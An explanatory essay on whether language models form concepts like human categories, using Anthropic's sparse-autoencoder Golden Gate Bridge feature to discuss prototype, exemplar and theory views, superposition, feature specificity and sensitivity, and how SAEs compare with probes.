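# Whether language models form concepts like human categories, and what the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows

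## Human categories and features inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers do not program concepts into it, so any concepts it has, such as those of birds or tax law, were acquired during this training. In May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported finding a pattern of internal activity in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge comes up in English, in another language or in a picture. They found it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity using only a few of its many units at a time. They did not give the SAE a list of things to look for.

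Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, partly support the view that language models form concepts much as people do. They argue that the models have acquired a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, but stress that the mechanisms diverge from human cognition. Assessing their argument requires some psychology and a little linear algebra.

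### Concepts and categories

A category is a set of things that people treat as alike for some purpose. The category "bird" consists of actual birds, such as robins, hens and penguins. A concept is the mental state by which someone represents the category. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho make the same distinction in *Categorization and Concepts*, and they stress how much a concept lets people infer. For example, someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess, without checking, that it has a beak and lays eggs.

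The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the view that concepts are mental representations as the default in cognitive science, but some philosophers identify a concept with an ability, such as telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. On that view, researchers would have to observe what a model can do, not just examine its internals, to settle whether it has a concept.

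On the classical view, the concept "bird" contains a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so everything that meets all of them is a bird and nothing else is. A definition that required feathers, a beak and egg-laying would exclude a plucked hen, which has no feathers, and a cock, which lays no eggs. A zoologist can repair the definition, but most people who know what a bird is cannot. A definition also doesn't explain why people waver over borderline cases. When experimenters repeat a question such as whether an olive is a fruit, people change their minds up to 22 percent of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

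The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people organise a category around a prototype, a summary of the attributes most common among its members. The prototype for birds might be a small, feathered, winged animal that sings and nests in trees. People are more likely to call an animal a bird the more it resembles this prototype and the less it resembles the prototypes of other categories. No single attribute is required, and the category's boundaries may be unclear.

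Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify things without using a summary of the category. On their exemplar view, a person stores individual cases and judges a new animal by its similarity to them, so the concept "bird" consists of the birds that person has met. A robin is easy to classify because it resembles many of them. The exemplar and prototype views make different predictions about familiar but atypical cases. On the exemplar view, someone who feeds penguins for a living should classify a penguin more accurately than an unfamiliar bird that is equally far from the average one, which a pure prototype view doesn't predict. Experiments with artificial dot patterns have favoured the exemplar view on this point. People are unlikely to store every bird they have seen, though, and more realistic versions of the view assume that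 they store only some cases or only part of each.

The theory view, which philosophers call the "theory theory", treats a concept as part of a body of background knowledge. Knowing what a bird is means knowing something about descent, bodies and growth, and categorising an animal means explaining what one sees. The psychologist Lance Rips asked people to imagine a bird that toxic waste had changed until it looked like an insect. Goldstone and colleagues recount that people judged the animal more similar to an insect but still a bird. Outward resemblance, whether to a prototype or to stored examples of birds, does not predict this judgement. But people's background beliefs differ, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it hard for the theory view to say when two people share a concept. It would presumably be even harder to say when a person and a language model do.

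Psychologists have not agreed on which of these views is right. Goldstone and colleagues observe, a little cynically, that researchers tend to find support for whichever view suits the materials they picked. They conclude that people use several kinds of representation and switch between them depending on the category. There is therefore no single standard for deciding whether a model's concept is like a human one. A model could match people's quick judgements of resemblance but fail on the poisoned bird example, or the reverse.

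### Typicality

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Typicality is easy to measure, which is one reason Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) could use ratings from the 1970s as a benchmark for language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*.

The best-known typicality ratings come from Rosch (1975), *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*. She asked 209 psychology students to rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including bird, fruit and furniture, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). She told them to judge how well each item fitted their own idea of the category, not how much they liked it, since someone might prefer to own a Pekinese but still consider a retriever a better example of a dog.

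When Rosch split the students into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher (1 would be perfect agreement). The raters were all native English speakers living in the United States, and the figure is best read as showing that this group had a very steady ranking. Any two of them might still rank the birds differently, because averages over a hundred people hide a good deal of individual disagreement.

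Typicality also predicts how people behave in tasks other than rating. According to Goldstone and colleagues, people are quicker to confirm that a typical item belongs to its category, name it sooner and more often when listing members, and more readily extend its properties to other members. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the most typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. A penguin is an atypical bird because it can't fly, as most birds can, and it swims like a fish.

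Typicality fits the prototype view, but exemplar models can produce it too. So even if a language model reproduced Rosch's ratings exactly, the match would not show which kind of concept the model had.

### One bridge and many bridges

Rosch's scale does not obviously apply to the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a single object rather than a category with good and poor examples, such as "bridge" or "landmark". A concept of it is an individual concept, like the concept of Paris or of one's own mother. In psychology, Goldstone and colleagues start from a definition of concepts that covers representations of individuals as well as classes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that accounts of conceptual structure have concentrated on categories, and the theories above mostly leave out individuals.

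A concept of an individual thing has to track that thing under different descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz note that a model may encounter the Golden Gate Bridge as San Francisco's most famous landmark, as the Art Deco structure across the Golden Gate Strait, or as the bridge painted "International Orange". Treating all these as one thing is an achievement, but a different one from seeing what a suspension bridge in California has in common with a plank over a ditch.

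Concepts of individuals may not depend on descriptions either. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a proper name refers to its bearer through a causal connection. Suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that Gödel killed him and took the credit. "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, even though the description everyone attaches to the name would fit Schmidt. By the same reasoning, a tourist who has most of the facts about the Golden Gate Bridge wrong can still be thinking about that bridge. Typicality ratings cannot show whether a language model has the right kind of causal connection to the things it names.

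A pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore primarily evidence about tracking one thing, and it may not even be that. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a pattern for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires checking what else activates the pattern.

### Numbers inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a stored list of numbers, called a static embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. For example, "bridge" starts with the same list in a sentence about a strait as in a sentence about a nose. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it, partly by bringing in information from other tokens, so in later layers the two lists for "bridge" differ and are called contextual embeddings. The list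 for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an activation equals the static embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

One might hope that each single unit of the network stood for one thing. Often it does not, and the same unit responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human. Researchers have therefore turned from single units to directions. An activation of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write the strong version of the idea as a sum:

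h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each φ is a direction (of length 1, for simplicity), and each α is the strength of that direction on the current token. Researchers estimate the strength of one direction by projection, which means multiplying φ and h position by position and adding the products. They can strengthen the concept by adding more of φ to h, then observe how the output changes. Barez and colleagues cite considerable support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that only some concepts work like this, and several counterexamples to the strong version, that every concept does. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

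A space can have no more directions at right angles to each other than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models get around this limit by letting directions overlap a little. In a toy example with two dimensions, three directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the Golden Gate Bridge, (−0.5, 0.87) for penguins and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax law. Each topic that is present adds its direction at strength 1.

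| Topics present | Activation | Bridge reading | Penguin reading | Tax law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bridge and penguins | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a negative reading counts as "absent", the readings are right when one topic is present. With two topics they are still right but half as strong, and with three the directions cancel and the information is lost. Packing three directions into two dimensions therefore works as long as few of them are active together. The first number of the activation changes for the bridge, penguins and tax law alike, which is how a single unit can come to respond to unrelated things.

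Real models have many more dimensions. Two directions picked at random in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the toy case, and even among a million such directions, no pair is likely to overlap by as much as 0.25. If fifty directions are active at full strength, together they add an error of about 0.2 to the reading for another direction. If a thousand are active, the error is as large as the signal. This is why researchers are interested in sparsity, which means that only a few directions are active on any one token.

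Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that a unit can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough units to represent each one separately, and that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. Finding such directions therefore does not prove that superposition occurs.

In a narrow sense, a "feature" is one unit of a trained sparse autoencoder, with a direction in the activation space and a strength on each token. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a structure in the model's activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By "concept" they mean any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, even if people have no description for it. These definitions suit a survey, but applied to the Golden Gate Bridge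 feature, they would settle by definition whether it belongs to the model and whether it corresponds to a concept. The narrow sense leaves both questions open.

### From a feature to a concept

The conclusion that language models form concepts as people do does not follow from the discovery of one feature. To get there one needs something like the following premises:

1. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, as opposed to bridges, landmarks or San Francisco in general.
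2. Nobody told the method to look for the bridge.
3. The feature belongs to the model and is not a product of the method.
4. The model uses the feature in the way that a person uses a concept.
5. The model's categories resemble human ones.
6. The resemblance is more than a copy of what people have written.

Each of these premises can fail while others hold. A sparse autoencoder might, without labels, pick out a direction that tracks the bridge perfectly but that the model never uses. A model might also track the bridge, use what it tracks, and still group birds in a way that no person would. That last possibility is easy to overlook because the fifth premise moves from one object to kinds of object. Evidence for it has to come from how the model represents things like robins and penguins, which further work on the bridge can't show.

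The sixth premise is included because the model learned from text that people wrote. A model might rank the robin above the penguin as an example of a bird only because people write about birds that way. The likeness to human categories would then be real, but it would be little evidence that the model had formed the category for itself. How much this should count against the model is debatable, since people also learn many of their categories from what others say.

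## How the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found and what it responds to

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the Golden Gate Bridge feature, along with millions of others, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Anthropic put the study online on May 21, 2024, and it appeared again as a preprint in May 2026, but the experiments date from 2024. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out in March 2024 and which Anthropic has replaced several times since. Earlier work had applied SAEs to much smaller models, including one with a single layer, so it was unclear before this study whether the method would work on a model in public use.

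The researchers trained their SAEs on activations from halfway through the model because they expected the middle layer to contain abstract features. Training on these activations also took less compute than training on the longer lists of numbers the model computes inside each layer.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths, one for each feature i in the dictionary:

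fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and the dot stands for the dot product, the same calculation used in a projection. The bias bᵢ is a single number, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. If the bias is negative, the feature becomes active only when the dot product exceeds the size of the bias.

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

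x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and c is a fixed list of numbers that is the same for every token. During training, the weights, biases and directions all change gradually so as to lower the average of this loss over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

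A toy example can use the three directions from the previous section: (1, 0) for the Golden Gate Bridge, (−0.5, 0.87) for penguins and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax law. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with every bias at −0.5, c at zero and λ at 1. Suppose a token about the bridge has the activation (4, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 4, −2 and −2. Adding the biases gives 3.5, −2.5 and −2.5, and ReLU changes these to 3.5, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (3.5, 0), so the squared error is 0.25, the penalty is 3.5 and the loss is 3.75.

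Other strengths would rebuild the activation better. Strengths of 5, 1 and 1 give exactly (4, 0) because the surplus cancels out, but their penalty is 7. The bridge feature alone at strength 4 is also exact and has a loss of 4. The loss is lowest when one feature is active and slightly too weak. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation "shrinkage" and believe it significantly harms SAEs.

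Suppose a token is about Alcatraz, the prison island in San Francisco Bay, and has the activation (1, 0.3). The toy dictionary has no Alcatraz feature. The bridge feature activates at 0.5 and the other two stay at zero. The reconstruction, (0.5, 0), is poor, but its loss of 0.84 is lower than the 1.09 from leaving every feature inactive. The bridge feature is therefore weakly active on a token that isn't about the bridge, because no other feature in the dictionary fits the token better.

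The real dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Some features were "dead", meaning that they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and about 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, or at most about one in 40,000 of those 12 million.

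The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations (their average squared distance from the mean). The features don't capture whatever the model represents in the remaining variance, which is up to 35% of the total.

### What activates the feature

The bridge feature's label, 34M/31164353, combines the name of the largest dictionary with the feature's number in it. The researchers started with the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The examples that Templeton and colleagues print all name the bridge in English. In one, a traveller hurries to see the bridge before sunset. Another describes the fort beside it, and a third mentions a structure that people compare to it because of its colouring. This evidence alone would fit a detector for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" just as well as a concept of the bridge.

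To test the feature in other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The feature was strongly active on every sentence, and no other feature had a higher average activation on any of them, so it isn't a detector for English words. But each sentence contains the bridge's name, either translated or spelled out in another script. The test therefore doesn't show whether the feature would respond to a description that leaves the name out, as an individual concept should.

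The feature's response to images is better evidence on this point, since a photograph of a bridge doesn't usually include its name. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and the feature was active on pictures of the bridge even though the SAE was trained only on text. But the researchers chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Their examples show that the feature can respond to a picture of the bridge, not how often it does.

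These are all tests of favourable cases. For a broader test, the researchers took roughly 1,000 activations of the feature, from weak to strong, and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the description "the Golden Gate Bridge". The scale was:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token in question.
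- 2: it is loosely related to the token, or related to the text around it.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activated it.

The researchers measured specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, by having Opus rate how well the activating text matched the feature's description. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, and Opus rated them highly consistent with the description. Ratings fell as activations weakened, and the weaker ones included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They warn that they chose this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, so it is not typical of the features in its dictionary.

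The strong activations suggest that the feature responds to this bridge in particular. A feature for bridges or famous sights in general should be about as active on the Brooklyn Bridge or the Eiffel Tower. The researchers also found a broader feature for tourist attractions, which responds to both the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge, so the method can produce both specific and general features.

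Templeton and colleagues measured how closely the directions of other features align with that of the bridge feature. The nearest included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County were further away, and features for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. Anthropic's public summary also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* as neighbours.

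Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's organisation corresponds, at least somewhat, to human ideas of similarity. That seems fair, but "similarity" is used broadly here. Most of the reported neighbours are things that people associate with the bridge, rather than things of the same kind. *Vertigo*, for example, has almost nothing in common with a suspension bridge except San Francisco. The neighbours are therefore poor evidence about whether the model groups bridges together.

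### The objection from the median activation

Soon after the study came out, a critic objected that the feature's name describes only its strongest activations, which are rare. By the study's own ratings, the text at the feature's median nonzero activation is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. One could therefore argue that the feature usually responds to something other than the bridge.

This is easy to overlook because the researchers divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled examples from each. A handful of strong activations therefore takes up as much room on the page as thousands of weak ones. Their best-known demonstration, in which Claude claimed to be the bridge, set the feature to ten times its maximum activation.

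But an irrelevant median is less damning than it sounds, because the bridge is a rare topic. Suppose that one token in a million is about the bridge and that the feature is active on all of these at strength 10. Suppose it is also active, at strength 0.5, on one in 100,000 of the remaining tokens. The numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works over 100 million tokens:

| Tokens | Number with the feature active | Total activation |
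|---|---|---|
| About the bridge | 100 | 1,000 |
| About something else | about 1,000 | about 500 |

About ten in eleven of the tokens that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature are unrelated to the bridge. But the feature is inactive on 99.999% of unrelated tokens, and two thirds of its total activation occurs on tokens related to the bridge.

Whether to count a feature's activations or add up their strengths depends on what the weak ones do. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also found that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much. A later evaluation published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread therefore gives more weight to strong activations.

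This reply is only partly convincing. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on what the model writes, and many weak activations could matter together even if each matters little. For example, a weak activation of the bridge feature might combine with other features to help represent San Francisco. So the critic has good reason to say that "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't describe everything the feature does. But the objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that a strong activation means the bridge has come up.

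There is also evidence that concept directions in general are most reliable at the top of their range. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied directions for labelled concepts such as "car" and "joy" in several models. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than the 98th percentile of those that didn't. The researchers could detect a concept best by using only the top 5 to 10% of the scores of tokens that belonged to it, and lowering the threshold let in too much noise. On one set of photographs, a rule based on the single highest-scoring token reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

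SAE features were the one exception to this, so the finding doesn't show that the bridge feature's behaviour is ordinary. For SAE features, detection worked about equally well across the range of thresholds, probably because the sparsity penalty had already removed much of the noise. Goldberg and colleagues' results therefore give less support to ignoring an SAE feature's weak activations than their main result suggests.

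### Why weak activations are less specific

Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the drop in specificity. The explanations imply different things about where weak activations should appear and what would eliminate them.

| Explanation | Where weak activations should occur | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Strength represents the model's confidence | Text that leaves it unclear whether the writer means the bridge | Further context, which should raise the strength or bring it to zero |
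| Strength represents closeness to a central case | Text that is plainly about something related, such as Alcatraz | Nothing much, since clearer text about Alcatraz is still about Alcatraz |
| The SAE separates features imperfectly | Different places for different SAEs | A better SAE |
| Overlapping directions interfere in the model | Text that strongly activates an overlapping direction, even one with an unrelated meaning | Less activity in the overlapping direction, but not a better description |
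| The description is slightly wrong | Text that fits the correct description | A better description |

The weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks fit the idea of central and peripheral cases much better than the confidence explanation, because it is usually clear that a passage about Alcatraz is not about a bridge. Still, a model that predicts text might use a mention of Alcatraz as evidence that the bridge will come up soon, so the weak responses could reflect a kind of confidence.

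In this pattern, Alcatraz is something people associate with the Golden Gate Bridge, not an atypical example of it. Typicality is different, because a penguin is a less typical bird than a robin but is still a bird.

Interference is harder to rule out because the features closest to the bridge feature are also related to it in meaning. Alcatraz should activate the bridge feature weakly whether the model represents a relation between the two places or merely fails to keep them apart. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for a feature that has nothing to do with San Francisco but overlaps with the bridge feature by accident. Inputs that activate this unrelated feature should also weakly activate the bridge feature if the cause is interference, but not if it is closeness to a central case.

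Later work gives some support to the possibility that the SAE is at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data with known features. Even in the easiest setting, three of four types of SAE failed to recover the features despite good reconstructions, and one of the three found only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty, found 99.9%, but only 43% in a harder setting. Since an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features, the 65% of variance explained doesn't rule out a poorly separated bridge feature. The tests don't show that the 2024 dictionaries were as bad, though, because artificial data differ from a language model's activations.

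### How much the feature misses

Evaluating a detector requires knowing both its specificity and its sensitivity, or how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Machine-learning papers usually call these precision and recall. A feature that responded only to the bridge at sunset would have perfect specificity for the Golden Gate Bridge but would miss most mentions of it.

The 2024 study hardly measured sensitivity. Researchers can measure specificity by looking only at texts that activate the feature, but to measure sensitivity they need a fair sample of texts about the concept, including ones that don't activate it. Templeton and colleagues saw no unbiased way to generate such a sample. They also suspected that many features represent something narrower than their descriptions suggest, so when a feature is inactive on a relevant text, the description might be too broad.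 They used the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check and left the rest to later work.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a first attempt, which its researchers asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens, for relevance to the Golden Gate Bridge and the three other concepts from the original study. Too few snippets were about the bridge to test its feature. The other three features were usually inactive, even on snippets rated highly relevant, although the researchers counted a feature as active if it responded to any token in a snippet. The feature for brain sciences did not respond to a passage about the growth of nerve fibres, and the one for tourist attractions did not respond to Angkor Wat.

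The researchers found other features that were active on some of the missed snippets, including one that responds near the word "brain". They suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic, although this didn't account for every clear case. It's uncertain how far this applies to the bridge, because a single structure with a distinctive name should be easier to cover than a subject as wide as "brain sciences".

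Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions of them. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They studied sparse autoencoders trained on smaller open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

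The features missed texts by the language model that were mostly good imitations of real examples. Human raters compared 62 imitations that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that had activated it, without knowing which texts were imitations. They judged 79% of the imitations indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

Anthropic's features missed most of the relevant text and most of Tian and colleagues' features did not, but the two studies measured different things. Anthropic tested features against a description that people had written, while Tian and colleagues tested them against more text of the kind that already activated them. A feature can respond reliably to discussions of neuroscience books, for example, and still miss most text about neuroscience.

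Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This is a reason for concern about the bridge feature, which comes from a dictionary of 34 million, but the trend may not hold for a different model and a dictionary that much larger. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude features active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. Anthropic had trouble finding text about the bridge, which suggests that the bridge feature might well fall below that threshold.

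Feature absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one, is one known cause of missed cases. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates it with a feature for words that start with S. The feature is active on seven out of ten such words, and other features, such as one for the word "short", cover the remaining three. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. If the largest dictionary had a separate feature for, say, the painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, the main bridge feature might not activate on passages about it.

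With artificial data, researchers know which features are present, so they can measure both specificity and sensitivity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this on a large scale, with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. In a smaller experiment, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combined pairs of features and found that SAE units that were active for each feature alone could switch off when both were present. Precision stayed close to 1 while recall dropped. The effect was clearest with ten underlying features and weaker with 50 or 100, especially in larger dictionaries. If something similar happens in language models, every example that activates a feature could fit its concept, yet the feature could still miss that concept in text that mixes topics.

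Combining several features can capture a concept better than a single feature does, but may still miss some of it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, for photographs of birds, groups of features matched human labels of the birds' attributes better than single features did. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared combinations of SAE features with a simple classifier trained on labelled images. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998 from the original activations, while the best combinations from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier had more help from the labels, but its score shows that the activations contained the information. Similarly, Claude 3 Sonnet may still represent the bridge when processing a passage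 that doesn't activate the bridge feature.

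## What the method finds on its own and what people supply

The classifier that outperformed SAE features on labelled images is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept in a model's activations. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. But the researcher has to choose the concept in advance, whereas the SAE that produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature was trained without a list of concepts.

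### Probes and unsupervised discovery

To train a probe for birds, a researcher collects texts, labels each one as about birds or not, and records the model's activation h for each. Training adjusts a list of weights w and a number b until w · h + b is positive for the texts about birds and negative for the rest. The researcher then has to test the probe on new texts, because a probe with 1,000 weights can almost always fit 1,000 training texts perfectly, even if the researcher labelled them by tossing a coin.

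If the probe passes the test, the activations contain enough information to tell birds from other things. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length in models' activations, mostly between 2016 and 2019. They urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. One reason is that a probe can detect a category that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has a direction for birds and another, at right angles to it, for bridges. A probe whose weights are the sum of the two directions will detect "bird or bridge" perfectly, but only because the researcher chose those labels.

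Unsupervised discovery means finding a feature with a method that receives no labels and no list of concepts to look for. A direction enters an SAE's dictionary because it helps to rebuild activations cheaply, and "bird or bridge" usually would not. In a toy example, a token about birds has the activation (4, 0), a token about bridges has (0, 4), and the penalty has a weight of 1. One SAE has a separate feature for each topic. Another has a single shared feature, which points halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). Their lowest possible losses are:

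| The token is about | Loss with separate features | Loss with one shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 3.75 | 10.58 |
| Bridges | 3.75 | 10.58 |
| Both | 7.50 | 5.41 |

The shared feature reconstructs the activation for a token about birds poorly because it can only produce a mixture of birds and bridges. An SAE with room for two features would therefore learn to separate the topics, regardless of what the researcher thought of them. Since a researcher can get a probe for almost any category by labelling examples of it, but can't get an SAE feature that way, the SAE feature is better evidence that the investigator didn't supply the category.

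The last row of the table shows a limit to this argument. If birds and bridges nearly always came up together, the shared feature would give a lower training loss, and the SAE would tend to merge the two topics even if the model kept them apart. An SAE feature can therefore reflect what tends to occur together in the training text, as well as how the model divides things up. This means that a feature may not be a category the model uses, even if it doesn't depend on the investigator.

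Templeton and colleagues describe a case in which researchers started with the wrong category. Othello-GPT is a small model that other researchers trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it would represent whether each square held a black or white piece. Instead, it represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Because players alternate, the same direction corresponds to "black" on one move and "white" on the next, so a simple probe for black pieces targets the wrong category. Templeton and colleagues point out that using an SAE would not have involved this assumption.

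An SAE would not necessarily have found the right answer. Templeton and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, who found only 9 of 180 board-state features with SAEs on Othello-GPT. Using an SAE doesn't require choosing which categories matter, but it does require assuming that a few active features are enough to describe each activation. That assumption may not suit a game board, where most squares can matter at once.

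Templeton and colleagues also compared some of their features with probes. They built each probe from the same few examples they had used to find the feature, by subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on examples with it. They couldn't interpret any probe direction from the texts that activated it most, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as expected. These results favour SAEs when examples are scarce but, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that probes are worse in general. A probe with thousands of labelled examples is a much stronger competitor.

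### What people choose

People still made several decisions that affected what the SAE could find and what readers would see.

| Decision | In the 2024 study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Text similar to what the model itself had learned from, without images or chats with users | Concepts that are rare in this text are unlikely to get a feature |
| Layer | The middle one | The SAE can't find what the model represents only in other layers |
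| Weight of the sparsity penalty | 5, after rescaling the activations | A heavier penalty leaves out weakly represented concepts |
| Dictionary size | About 1, 4 and 34 million features | A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts |
| Features to display | Mostly ones that researchers found by searching for a topic | Readers see concepts that somebody thought of looking for |

When one feature is active alone, the strength that minimizes the loss is its projection minus half the penalty's weight, which in the toy example is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If a concept contributes less than half the penalty's weight to the activation, its feature stays at zero. The study's penalty weight of 5 isn't comparable with the toy value of 1 because the researchers rescaled the activations first. Dictionary size also affects which features appear. Near the bridge feature, the two larger dictionaries contain a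 group of earthquake features that has no counterpart in the smallest. SAEs that start from different random weights can also learn different features from the same data.

People also influenced the method less obviously, by favouring versions whose output they could interpret. Templeton and colleagues say there is no "ground truth" for how to balance accuracy against sparsity. They relied on the training loss partly because dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features. They also tried another form of penalty, which improved their substitute measures of quality but made the features harder to interpret, and they counted this as a failure. Their preference is reasonable in a study that aimed to make a model understandable, but it somewhat weakens the output as evidence that a model's categories are human-like. This is less of a problem for the bridge feature, because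 nobody tuned the method towards bridges.

People also had to find the feature among millions of others. The researchers' main strategy was to give the model a prompt about a topic and see which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- a feature for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
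- a feature for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again across languages
- a feature for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

For images they needed a further step, because some features were active on almost any picture. They removed features that were also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge. In one case, involving insecure computer code, they trained a classifier on labelled examples to pick out the relevant feature. The search for features was therefore often supervised, although the SAE's training was not.

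A search through a large dictionary of features can turn up coincidences. If each of 12 million working features had a one-in-a-million chance of looking like a detector for some topic, a researcher would expect about 12 false matches for that topic. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation for the bridge feature, because the same feature was the most active one on sentences about the bridge in six languages and was also active on photographs of it. The search is more of a concern for claims about the dictionary as a whole, because a page of striking examples doesn't show how many searches failed. It is therefore useful that the researchers also measured which concepts had features and which did not.

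### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues began with names of things, such as "the physicist Richard Feynman". They gave each name to the model and took the five features most active on the name's last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described each feature, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. The description "mid-20th-century physicists, such as Richard Feynman" was too broad, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" was just specific enough.

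By this test, even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The model could list all of the boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them.

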